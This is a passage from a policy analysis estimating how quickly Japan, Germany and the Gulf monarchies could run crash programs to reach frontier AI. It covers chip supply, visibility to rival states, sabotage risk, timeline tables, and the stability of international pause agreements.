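Leicht expects American pressure to spread to trade and security cooperation. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. An additional tariff of ten percentage points would amount to up to €50 billion a year, almost half the annual cost of his program, although American buyers would bear part of it.

Military dependence may matter more. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and their air forces rely on American aircraft or spare parts. Europe also buys more than half of its liquefied natural gas from American suppliers, and some of that gas might power the program's data centers. A government would have to decide whether frontier AI was worth a weaker defense during the program. A state that feels threatened by a neighbor could easily decide that it wasn't.

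The EU would also be slow to respond. Its law against economic coercion gives the European Commission up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about two more to decide whether it counts as coercion. Agreeing on a threat in advance would avoid some of this delay.

Carrying out the threat would weaken it for the future. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean electronics makers needed. South Korean chip production continued. Companies found other sources, including a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium, and the government paid for domestic production. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, South Korea depended less on Japan. Replacing ASML would take far longer than replacing a chemical, but the US government has already agreed to invest in xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for lithography.

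A coalition that uses its leverage to secure chips cannot also use it to demand access to American models. Leicht accepts this and calls the shield a highly risky bet. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider a position in the supply chain valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. On their view, a state gives up a great deal if it uses that position to protect a program that may fail.

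The shield might delay or narrow a ban, but it does not justify assuming open supply throughout. Analysts should not average the two cases either, since the waits for the larger fleet's chips differ by more than three years. They should give both figures and say which events would lead from one to the other.

### Why a leader might tolerate the program

A simpler reason the chips might keep coming is that American officials may not believe the program will work. Leicht's shield relies partly on this, since he assumes they would "rather tolerate a European project they dismiss" than risk their own supply chain. They would have grounds for dismissing it after years of European plans that fell short.

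Leading states have underestimated how quickly followers would catch up before. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949. The United States was watching the Soviet Union closely as an adversary, and would presumably pay less attention to an ally.

If Washington tolerated the program only because it doubted the program would work, that tolerance would end once the program began to succeed. Leicht expects that intelligence agencies might then press for a ban, fearing the spread of advanced capabilities. The program also has to convince experienced researchers and its own parliament that it will succeed, and Washington can hear those arguments too. A budget of hundreds of billions of dollars would also make the program hard to dismiss as symbolic.

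The program should take delivery of its chips as early as it can, even if some sit in storage until there is electricity to run them. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Berg and Ho assume, a chip loses about 12% of its value in six months of storage. That is a small loss for getting the chips before an export ban can block them, though a ban could still cut off spare parts and software updates.

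### What outsiders can see

Other states can't react to a crash program until they notice it. A large data center is hard to hide because it needs so much cooling equipment. Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI data centers, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the chips can use.

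A fleet that used 1.4 GW would need more than 900 large chillers if each removed 1.5 MW of heat. It would also need substations or rows of turbines, and builders have to clear the land long before any of this equipment arrives. At Huawei's Horinger site, the first building opened 20 months after the land was cleared. Anyone who knew where to look could have spotted the project for most of that time.

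Satellite images show much less about what is inside. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power at Horinger is about four times its lowest, and an image cannot show whether a building trains models or serves bank customers. Epoch AI's database also covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide when it launched in November 2025.

Other parts of a program don't show up in photographs. A laboratory can hire engineers one at a time, although the departure of a famous researcher usually makes the news. Better algorithms exist only in people's heads and on their computers. The hardest change to see is probably a government takeover of data centers that already run at full power for commercial customers, because the buildings would look the same afterward.

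A simple subtraction gives the warning that others receive:

**warning time = time to target − months until others notice**

A program that relies on new data centers might take 37 months: 2 for the decision, 24 to build the sites, and 11 for experiments and training. If satellites detect the construction in month 5, other states have 32 months' warning. A program that uses existing data centers might take 19 months: 2 for the decision, 6 to assemble the team, and 11 for experiments and training. If a displaced customer or an employee reveals it in month 7, other states have 12 months' warning. The second program would be smaller, but a state with a large commercial fleet could use it to reach a given target sooner while giving other states less warning.

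The United States would usually be the first to learn of a crash program, because its companies sell the chips, run many of the data centers and employ the researchers the program would try to hire. Germany and Japan would also have to pass budgets in public. An Emirati program paid for by sovereign wealth funds would be easier to keep secret, at least until the chip orders became large.

### The exposed period

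A state pursuing nuclear weapons is in the most danger between the discovery of its program and the program's success. During that time, other states may attack because it does not yet have a weapon to deter them.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid may have made Iraq more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons capability without a firm commitment. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a larger, secret program based on enrichment.

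The attacks on Iran in June 2025 had a similarly mixed result. Israel struck first, and American bombers then hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and afterwards inspectors could not confirm where it was. American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to about two years. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began another round of strikes on Iran.

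An AI program would also be exposed, probably for one to three years. Data centers are easier to damage than a plant under a mountain like Fordow, and they need power lines and cooling equipment that stand in the open. But an attack on them would destroy less of the program. The team could keep copies of the model's parameters elsewhere, much as Iran may have moved its uranium, and most of the researchers would probably survive. Replacing 300,000 H100-equivalents and their sites would take roughly 6 to 18 months under emergency conditions, if suppliers were willing to sell again.

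### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals will deter states from making an open bid for dominance in AI. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state with much better AI than everyone else might dominate the others, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project. They could start with spying and covert interference and, in the extreme, attack data centers.

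Critics have mostly questioned whether the threat is clear and reliable enough to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence rests on a visible attack and near-certain retaliation, while AI progress is gradual and a saboteur could not be sure of success. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor indicators of progress because a better algorithm can appear without them, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact thresholds.

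The critics are probably right about the later stages of a latent state's program, but less so about the beginning. Outsiders need a source inside a laboratory to know whether it has made a breakthrough. But a state with few chips has to buy or seize a great many before it can train anything near the frontier, and outsiders see that stage best. The threat of obstruction is therefore most credible against a program that starts with few chips, though such a program also worries the leaders least.

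The nuclear record suggests that the United States would not threaten an ally in this way. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or to consider doing so, if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. Despite the Second World War, neither Germany nor Japan fits this description today.

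The United States has stopped some allies more easily, by pressuring them. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work. Under American pressure, Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved that year. Taiwan depended on American protection, as South Korea did when it gave up its French reprocessing plant. France depended on the United States less and built its bomb despite American obstruction.

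The United States is therefore much more likely to cut off chip deliveries to a German or Japanese program than to attack its data centers. China or Russia might be more willing to sabotage the program, particularly if they expected it to strengthen an American ally. The Emirates face a more immediate danger, because their data centers are within range of Iranian missiles.

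## Three worked estimates: Japan, Germany and the Gulf monarchies

Japan, Germany and the United Arab Emirates could each pay for a serious attempt at frontier AI, but each would face a different obstacle. To be comparable, the estimates use the same fleet sizes for all three countries. For a race against a moving frontier, the fleet is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the frontier were frozen, 300,000 should be enough, because the leaders' training runs would have stopped growing.

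The formula for time to target needs one refinement. It assumed that the team starts work only when the chips are running, but a team can train its early, weaker models on chips the country already has. Only the last generation of models needs the full fleet:

**time to a near-frontier model = decision delay + the later of (team + all generations) and (fleet + last generation)**

"Fleet" means the months until the chips have arrived and been connected to power. One generation takes about 11 months, two take 21 and three take 32.

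The result is a model about three months behind the best public ones, which is where Moonshot is now. This assumes that other developers keep publishing open-weight models for the team to learn from. If the leaders keep advancing, closing that gap takes another 3/(r − 1) months, where r is the state's speed relative to theirs. That is 6 months if r is 1.5 and 12 if r is 1.25. If the leaders stop advancing, it takes 3/r months, or about two.

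### Japan

Japan has few AI chips for an economy of its size, and private companies own most of them. The largest domestic owner is probably SoftBank, a telecoms and investment group. In July, SoftBank (2025) reported more than 10,000 AI chips of several types, with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops, equal to about 13,700 H100s. In December, SoftBank (2025) announced another 1,224 Blackwells, which brings the total to nearly 17,000 H100-equivalents.

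The largest state-controlled cluster is ABCI 3.0, which belongs to AIST, the national research institute. Introl's *Japan AI Infrastructure* (2025) puts it at 6.2 exaflops, or about 6,200 H100-equivalents, and reports that the cloud company Sakura Internet was expanding to 10,800 chips. Altogether, domestic owners probably have about 40,000 H100-equivalents. American cloud companies have more in Japan but don't publish figures by country. According to Epoch AI, five of them own 71% of the world's AI compute. If their share is the same in Japan, the country has roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents, but a crash program could count on only the 40,000. In 100 days, those could do about a third of the computation used to train Grok 3, which is plenty for a practice model.

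Japan should have far more computing power by mid-2028. Noetra, the company the state chose to develop models for robots, plans to start building its cluster of 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028. IDC (2026) estimates that the cluster will be at least 30 times as fast as ABCI 3.0 in 8-bit arithmetic, which would make it equal to about 186,000 H100s. NVIDIA (2026) puts the site's power supply at 140 MW, enough for a similar number, 175,000 H100-equivalents, at Blackwell's efficiency. Such a cluster could repeat Grok 4's training in about 80 days.

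The government could not simply order Noetra to do that. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* describes it as a private consortium in which SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda hold the majority. The economy ministry has committed up to ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) over five years, but only the first two years of funding are fixed, and the rest depends on annual reviews. A crash program would have to replace the reviews with guaranteed money and change the company's purpose.

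Noetra's schedule is still useful for estimating construction time. It allows 14 months for a 140 MW site, and two such sites built side by side would house the smaller fleet. Construction has not started yet, so a range of 12 to 18 months seems reasonable.

The larger fleet would need ten such sites. Its 1.4 GW is only a little over 1% of Japan's electricity output, but the grid is poorly suited to supplying it. Eastern and western Japan run at different frequencies, and the converters between them can carry only a few gigawatts. New grid connections are also slow. The telecom company NTT is negotiating to build a data center of up to 500 MW for Anthropic near Osaka. AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia, reports that the site would partly open in 2028 and rely at first on sources such as fuel cells, because connecting to the grid takes so long.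 Even with emergency measures, Japan would probably need 24 to 30 months for 1.4 GW.

Japan's constitution has no emergency clause, but the government has strong powers over electricity. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15%. It has less control over private chips. RCR Wireless (2025) reported that the economy ministry had certified SoftBank's AI platform under its economic security framework. The certification gives the ministry some influence over the company, but probably no right to take the machines unless parliament passes a law.

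Japan has more people who have trained language models than most states behind the frontier do. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, the start-up Preferred Networks and NTT have all built models from scratch. Noetra has brought together engineers from several companies, so part of a team for a crash program already exists. But none of these companies has come near the frontier. SB Intuitions designed its Sarashina models mainly for Japanese users. In Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute behind frontier models.

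A Japanese program would probably rely on domestic engineers. Few researchers in San Francisco speak Japanese, and Japanese employers rarely pay American salaries. The team would then take 6 to 12 months to assemble and need two or three generations of models. With the larger fleet, the fast and slow estimates are:

- Fast: 1 month to decide, 24 for the fleet and 11 for the last generation, or 36 in total.
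- Slow: 6 months to decide, 12 to assemble the team and 32 for three generations, or 50 in total.

Electricity is the slowest track in the fast estimate, and people are the slowest in the slower one. For the smaller fleet, people are the slowest track in both estimates, so Japan would gain little by building faster.

Japan would have a better chance than Germany or the Gulf states of making its own chips if the United States refused to sell it any. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese chipmaker, plans to mass-produce advanced processors from 2027, eventually on 25,000 silicon wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of the H100's, so if half of them worked, the plant could make 750,000 a month, more than twice the number in the smaller fleet. But Rapidus has never produced in volume. It depends on American machines and on technology from IBM, and it would still need high-bandwidth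 memory, packaging and a chip design. If it got all of these despite the American refusal, Japan might have chips in about 24 months instead of 48 to 60, but an American government determined to stop the program would probably prevent that.

### Germany

A crash program in Germany could count on about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Around 24,000 are in JUPITER, which is state-owned. The rest are in Deutsche Telekom's new data center in Munich, which has nearly 10,000 Blackwell chips, according to GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026). Those chips would be equivalent to up to 25,000 H100s, though some are a weaker type. The German state owns more than a quarter of Telekom, so it has influence over the company but not full control.

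Estimates of the number of AI chips in Germany differ by a factor of more than seven. Telekom said the Munich site would raise the country's AI computing power by 50% (The Decoder, *10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs set to increase Germany's AI capacity*), which implies about 50,000 H100-equivalents before it opened and 75,000 afterwards. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) lists 51,000. But the industry association Bitkom (2026) puts German data center capacity for AI and high-performance computing at 530 MW in 2025, enough to run about 380,000 H100s. Some of that capacity may be empty or used for ordinary scientific computing, while the lower counts probably miss chips whose owners don't publicize them.

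The Munich site was also built quickly. Telekom and its partners needed six months, according to Converge Digest, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect Germany to take 42 months to get its first chips running, the longest of the ten countries they studied. The partners saved time by using the underground floors of a former bank building, as heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich* describes. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site draws about 20 MW. Twelve such sites would house the smaller fleet, so Germany could house it in six months if it found enough buildings with strong grid connections. Otherwise, 18 months is more realistic.

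For the larger fleet, Germany would have to use old industrial land, some of which already has gigawatt-scale grid connections, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. For example, a smelter at Neuss stopped making aluminum in 2023. At its full capacity of about 160,000 tons a year, it would have drawn roughly 250 MW, almost exactly what the smaller fleet needs. The larger fleet would need five or six connections of that size, and other companies may have already claimed some of them.

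The liquefied gas terminals are the best guide to how much an emergency law would help. The first took less than a year to build, and Wilhelmshaven 2 took almost three years. Building a gigawatt of computing is a bigger job than building a pier, so 18 to 36 months is a fair range for the larger fleet. Europe 2031 forecasts slower progress, with most of the extra capacity opening in 2030 or 2031 if Europe decided in 2026 to host much more computing, but it does not assume a wartime effort.

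The wait should shrink as ordinary construction proceeds. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW of AI data centers in Europe by 2031, 9% of it (about 1.9 GW) in Germany. Bitkom forecasts 2 GW for AI and high-performance computing in 2030. A program that began then could take over existing sites instead of building new ones, although foreign companies would own many of the chips inside.

The German government can take control of energy companies in an emergency. In 2022 it placed Gazprom's German subsidiary under trusteeship and later nationalized Uniper, the country's largest gas importer. Parliament would need to pass a new law to extend those powers to data centers. An older law allows the state to direct industrial production, but normally only after two-thirds of the Bundestag has declared a state of tension or defense.

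Germany's main weakness is a shortage of people who have trained frontier language models. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large language models in 2024, and its last ones were far smaller than the frontier models at the time. Germany does have engineers who can train other kinds of models, since Black Forest Labs makes some of the best image generators and DeepL makes translation systems. Many Germans also work in American laboratories, but nobody knows how many would return. Without them, a German team would need about as long as a Japanese team to catch up.

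The fast estimate is 1 month to decide, 18 for the fleet and 11 for the last generation, or 30 in total. The slow estimate is 6 + 36 + 11 = 53 months. In both, electricity is the slowest track for the larger fleet.

If its chip supply were cut off, Germany could still use JUPITER and the Munich site together. At 40% utilization and in 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about 300 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Better methods would make the model stronger than Grok 4, but the run would leave no chips for experiments or for hospitals and ministries that had lost their foreign AI. The plant TSMC is building in Dresden would not help much, because it will make older types of chips, mainly for cars and industry.

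### Germany with European partners

European partners would help Germany most with people and sites. France has Mistral, whose engineers have trained large models and whose new cluster of 13,800 Nvidia chips was starting up this year, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Those chips provide about as much computing power as 34,500 H100s, and adding them would cut the emergency run from about 300 days to about 170. France also has sites beside power stations, and the Nordic countries already host much of Europe's AI computing.

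With these partners, a team might assemble in 3 to 9 months and succeed with its first or second generation, and the larger fleet might take 18 to 24 months. Negotiations would offset much of the gain. The table uses an assumed rate of progress of 1.25 to 1.5 times the leaders' rate for Germany alone and 1.5 times for the coalition.

| Approach | Decision | Months to a model three months behind | Months to draw level |
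|---|---|---|---|
| Germany alone | 1 to 6 | 30 to 53 | 36 to 65 |
| Coalition agreed first | 9 to 18 | 38 to 53 | 44 to 59 |
| Germany starts, partners join within months | 1 to 6 | 30 to 41 | 36 to 47 |

A coalition that negotiates first is slower than Germany alone if all goes well, and only slightly faster if things go badly. If Germany starts alone and others join soon after, the slow estimate falls by a year and a half. The third row is optimistic about politics, because partners would have to accept a program they had little part in designing. They would also have to join early, since in the slow estimate the team has only about five months to spare before it delays everything else.

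### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Published figures for AI computing in the Gulf can greatly overstate installed capacity. TRG Datacenters credits the Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, but the whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). TRG's totals must therefore consist mostly of announced projects.

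The chips that American authorities have licensed are a better guide. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had in the Emirates, or had permission to bring there, chips equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. The same month, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s. The largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building for OpenAI and others. Its developers planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. If they did and filled it with chips, the site would hold the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s.

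The Emirates might therefore have between 100,000 and 350,000 H100-equivalents, more than Japan or Germany at the upper end. But American companies operate many of them and would not let a foreign government use them to compete with American AI. The state's own share is probably below 90,000, and neither Gulf government publishes the size of its largest cluster. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 chips, but the license covers only 6% of them. Air Street Press finds a similar gap between plans and working machines elsewhere, with just under 5% of the newest Nvidia systems in its index running.

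Electricity is the Gulf's great advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months to first chips in the Emirates under normal commercial conditions, the shortest time in their study. In an emergency, the rulers could take power from industry. Emirates Global Aluminium, which belongs to the governments of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, made about 2.7 million tons of aluminium a year before the war with Iran. At 14 megawatt-hours per ton, its smelters drew more than 4 GW, three times what the larger fleet needs. Air conditioning also makes demand peak in summer, so power stations have spare capacity for much of the year. In peacetime, the Emirates could probably power the smaller fleet in 6 to 12 months and the larger one in 18 to 24.

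One or two months is enough for the decision, because the Gulf rulers can decide quickly and govern by decree. They can give orders to ministries, utilities and state companies, but not to Microsoft's engineers in Seattle.

The Gulf's research base is small but has produced some respectable models. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. The institute trained it on computers rented from Amazon, and it was weaker than GPT-4, which had been released six months earlier. In 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia's best-known model, ALLaM, specializes in Arabic.

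Most of the researchers behind these models are foreigners, as they would be in a crash program. The Emirates can offer very high pay without income tax. The estimate therefore assumes they recruit experienced people in 3 to 9 months and succeed with the first or second generation of models. Saudi Arabia would probably take 6 to 12 months to recruit them and also build more slowly.

For the larger fleet, the Emirates' fast estimate is 1 + 18 + 11 = 30 months, and the slow estimate is 2 + 24 + 11 = 37 months. Construction is the slowest track in these estimates, but they depend most on whether the United States allows the chip exports. A program that aimed to match American AI would immediately test whether the United States would keep the Emirates' exemption from licensing, and Saudi Arabia has no exemption.

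### Data centers in range of Iran

The 2026 war showed that an enemy can hit Gulf data centers. An Iranian Shahed drone struck one that belonged to Amazon Web Services, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the fighting also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive construction materials. Some data center developers relaxed their rules on working in person, but crews still have to install equipment such as transformers on site.

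By one estimate they cite, the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At Leicht's prices, the smaller fleet and its buildings would be worth about $12 billion, so insuring them at that rate would cost $600 million. A wealthy state could bear the risk itself, but the private companies that build and equip its data centers might not.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a short war that delays construction by 6 months and a long one that delays it by 12, but they stress that good data on the war's effects is scarce. In the long war, the Emirates would need 48 to 61 months to catch up with a moving frontier, instead of 36 to 49, making them slower than Germany in the fast estimate. The delay could be longer, because the scenarios cover slower construction and higher costs but not the loss of a finished site. Some of the foreign researchers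 would probably also leave.

The Emirates could spread the fleet over several sites so that one attack could not destroy it all. But more sites would need more air defense, and the training run would depend on the links between them. Japan and Germany have powerful neighbors too, but neither has recently been at war with one.

### The inputs and the results

These are the inputs in months, assuming open supply and no war. Some rest on published figures, and others are judgments.

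| Input | Japan | Germany | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Past emergency budgets for Japan and Germany; judgment for the Gulf |
| Core team | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 | 3 to 9 | 6 to 12 | Judgment, based on xAI and Meta |
| All generations | 21 to 32 | 21 to 32 | 11 to 21 | 11 to 21 | Judgment, checked against five companies |
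| Chips, 300,000 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 | Epoch AI's lead times |
| Chips, 1.7 million | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18 | Judgment, based on the same lead times and TSMC's forecast |
| Power, 240 MW | 12 to 18 | 6 to 18 | 6 to 12 | 9 to 15 | Noetra's schedule; Munich site; judgment for the Gulf |
| Power, 1.4 GW | 24 to 30 | 18 to 36 | 18 to 24 | 24 to 30 | Judgment, using American sites and German gas terminals |

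The speed relative to the leaders, 1.25 to 1.5, is also a judgment. Few of the power figures come from projects of the right size in the country being estimated, and no source gives a time to power for Saudi Arabia.

If supply is denied, the state can adapt an open-weight model, using existing teams and chips that it requisitions in one to three months. It could also aim to train its own frontier model, but it would first have to make chips.

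| State | Supply open, moving frontier: three months behind | Supply open, moving frontier: level | Supply open, frozen frontier | Supply denied: adapted open-weight model | Supply denied: own frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 36 to 50 | 42 to 62 | 30 to 52 | 7 to 17 | 60 or more |
| Germany | 30 to 53 | 36 to 65 | 30 to 52 | 7 to 17 | 60 or more |
| Emirates | 30 to 37 | 36 to 49 | 20 to 34 | 7 to 13 | 60 or more |
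| Saudi Arabia | 36 to 43 | 42 to 55 | 23 to 37 | 7 to 13 | 60 or more |

The narrow ranges for the Gulf are misleading because they leave out war and American refusal, the two things most likely to go wrong there. In the last column, 60 months is the minimum if the frontier stops advancing. If the leaders kept advancing, a state that had to build a chip industry first would probably never catch up.

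The estimates in the frozen column hold only if 300,000 H100-equivalents are enough. If the largest runs at the time of the freeze were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the high estimate for late 2026, a run of that size would take about 480 days on those chips instead of 100. The estimates would then rise by about a year, unless the state bought more chips or found more efficient methods.

### Leicht's two years

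Every estimate above for a moving frontier is longer than the two years Leicht thinks his coalition would need if things go well. The difference comes almost entirely from the inputs.

Leicht counts from the launch of the program, so his estimate excludes the time taken to decide on it. Suppose that the first clusters open after 6 months, a team from the leading laboratories takes another 11 to succeed with its first generation, and the program then closes the remaining three-month gap in 6 months by moving at 1.5 times the leaders' speed. The total is 6 + 11 + 6 = 23 months. His guess therefore fits the same arithmetic if nearly everything goes right.

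He also doesn't wait for the whole fleet. If the Emirates tried to catch a moving frontier with the smaller fleet, their fast estimate would fall from 36 months to 24, the same as Leicht's. Germany's would fall only from 36 to 34, because its team would become the slowest track. Moonshot's record suggests that a modest fleet can get close to the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that one can catch up, since the leaders' fleets have been growing about fourfold a year.

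Leicht's first milestone is easier to believe. It is a model a few months behind the frontier, finished within months of the first clusters coming online. A team that starts from an open-weight model needs about five months to adapt it, and could do much of that work on rented chips before the first cluster opens. The finished model would be a few months behind the frontier mainly because the open-weight model was already that far behind.

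### The inputs that matter most

If the frontier keeps moving, the time needed to catch up depends most on how fast the state progresses relative to the leaders. At 1.1 times their speed, closing the last three months of the gap takes 30 months instead of 6 to 12. A government cannot know its relative speed until its team has trained a few models.

The other important inputs differ by country:

- **Japan** would gain most from experienced recruits. If it could hire as the Emirates are assumed to, its estimate for a frozen frontier would fall from 30 to 52 months to 26 to 38.
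- **Germany** depends on its emergency law. If the larger fleet had to wait 54 to 60 months for power, as it might under ordinary rules, drawing level with a moving frontier would take 72 to 89 months instead of 36 to 65.
- **The Emirates and Saudi Arabia** depend on American permission. A refusal would raise the Emirates' estimate from 36 to 49 months to at least 60, and probably to never if the frontier kept moving.

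Japan and Germany can improve their most important input before any crisis, by recruiting people or by preparing a law and a list of sites. The Gulf monarchies can do much less about theirs. They can only import and install as many chips as possible while the United States allows it.

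## What latent states mean for an agreement to restrain AI

The United States and China lead AI development, so most plans to pause it start with an agreement between them. Latent states matter because they could keep working while the leaders paused. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest country to catch up "likely in a couple of years". They show no calculation for the second figure, but it fits the 20 to 52 months estimated above for reaching a frozen frontier.

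The argument that latent states undermine restraint has five steps:

1. A pause freezes the frontier.
2. Chips and published methods keep improving.
3. States outside the agreement therefore need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier.
4. The signatories start to fear that an outsider will overtake them.
5. One signatory leaves, and the others follow.

Much of this depends on what the agreement bans and on who can still buy chips.

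### What improves during a pause

Most proposals limit the size of training runs, because inspectors can count chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers would still improve their models through better data and algorithms. The frontier would therefore keep moving, though more slowly, and an outsider would need somewhat longer to reach it than if it were frozen.

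Scher and his co-authors want a stricter freeze. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; Grok 4's run used 500 times as much. It also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but lets people keep using existing models. An outsider could pass the limit on new training almost at once, since JUPITER can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 hours, but would need far longer to match the best existing models.

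The research ban matters because better methods reduce the number of chips a state needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The table applies that rate to the 300,000 H100-equivalents assumed above for reaching a frozen frontier. The last column starts with ten times as many chips, in case the largest runs before the pause used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

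| Years into the pause | Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Chips needed if the frontier is at the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 4 | 3,700 | 37,000 |

At this rate, Japan (about 40,000 usable H100-equivalents) and Germany (about 50,000) could try to match the frozen frontier after two to four years with the chips they already have.

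Better methods would help latent states most if other states refused to sell them chips. Germany would no longer have to build a chip industry first, so its minimum time would fall from 60 months to 30. If the Emirates could still buy chips, their fast estimate would fall only from 20 months to 17, because they would still have to recruit a team and train a model.

The trend may not last through a pause. Researchers need many chips to find better methods, and the laboratories that run most of the experiments would have stopped. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

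Faster chips help an outsider only if it can buy them. But a freeze also preserves the value of the chips the outsider already owns, because a chip that is useful for matching a frozen frontier in the first year is still useful in the fourth if it still works.

### Gan's model of a shrinking lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to ask how long a pause between two rivals can last. The model has a leader and a follower. The follower does its own research and also absorbs some of what the leader already knows. Each month it absorbs a fixed share of the gap between them:

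**follower's monthly progress = own research + (share absorbed × gap)**

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less left to absorb. Eventually it depends mostly on its own, slower research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after this many months:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / share absorbed**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's absorption rate when the leader stops, divided by the speed of its own research.

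Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower absorbs 13.2% of the remaining gap and adds 3.4 units through its own research. It starts at 16.6 units a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months if it kept that pace. But after six months it has closed only 69 units, and it absorbs about four units a month instead of 13. The last 31 units take another six months. The leader therefore stays ahead for 12 months, although its lead was only six months.

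Gan then adds growing compute. Both countries stop capability research during the pause, but they keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. That is about as fast as OpenAI's has grown. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips to cheat with:

| Month of the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
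| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but the leader has less time to respond in rows where the follower could close that gap faster.

The rest of the model covers whether both countries would still want the agreement. In the main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't react in time, but only 1.0 if inspectors expose it early enough for the other side to restart. A 32% chance of early exposure is therefore enough to make cheating no better than pausing, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a cautious government would probably want stronger inspections.

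As the follower's catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. Under Gan's cost assumptions, inspections are no longer worth their cost once the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the inputs. Cooperation holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the agreement never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. The date moves earlier, to month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its program, and later, to month 25.5, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it.

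Gan assumes all of these values, including the initial 12 months. That figure and the six-month lag come from another group's scenario, and matching both implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share nobody has measured. The dates are therefore illustrative. The more reliable result is that a pause becomes harder to keep if compute keeps growing, even when the visible gap does not change.

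### A third state outside the agreement

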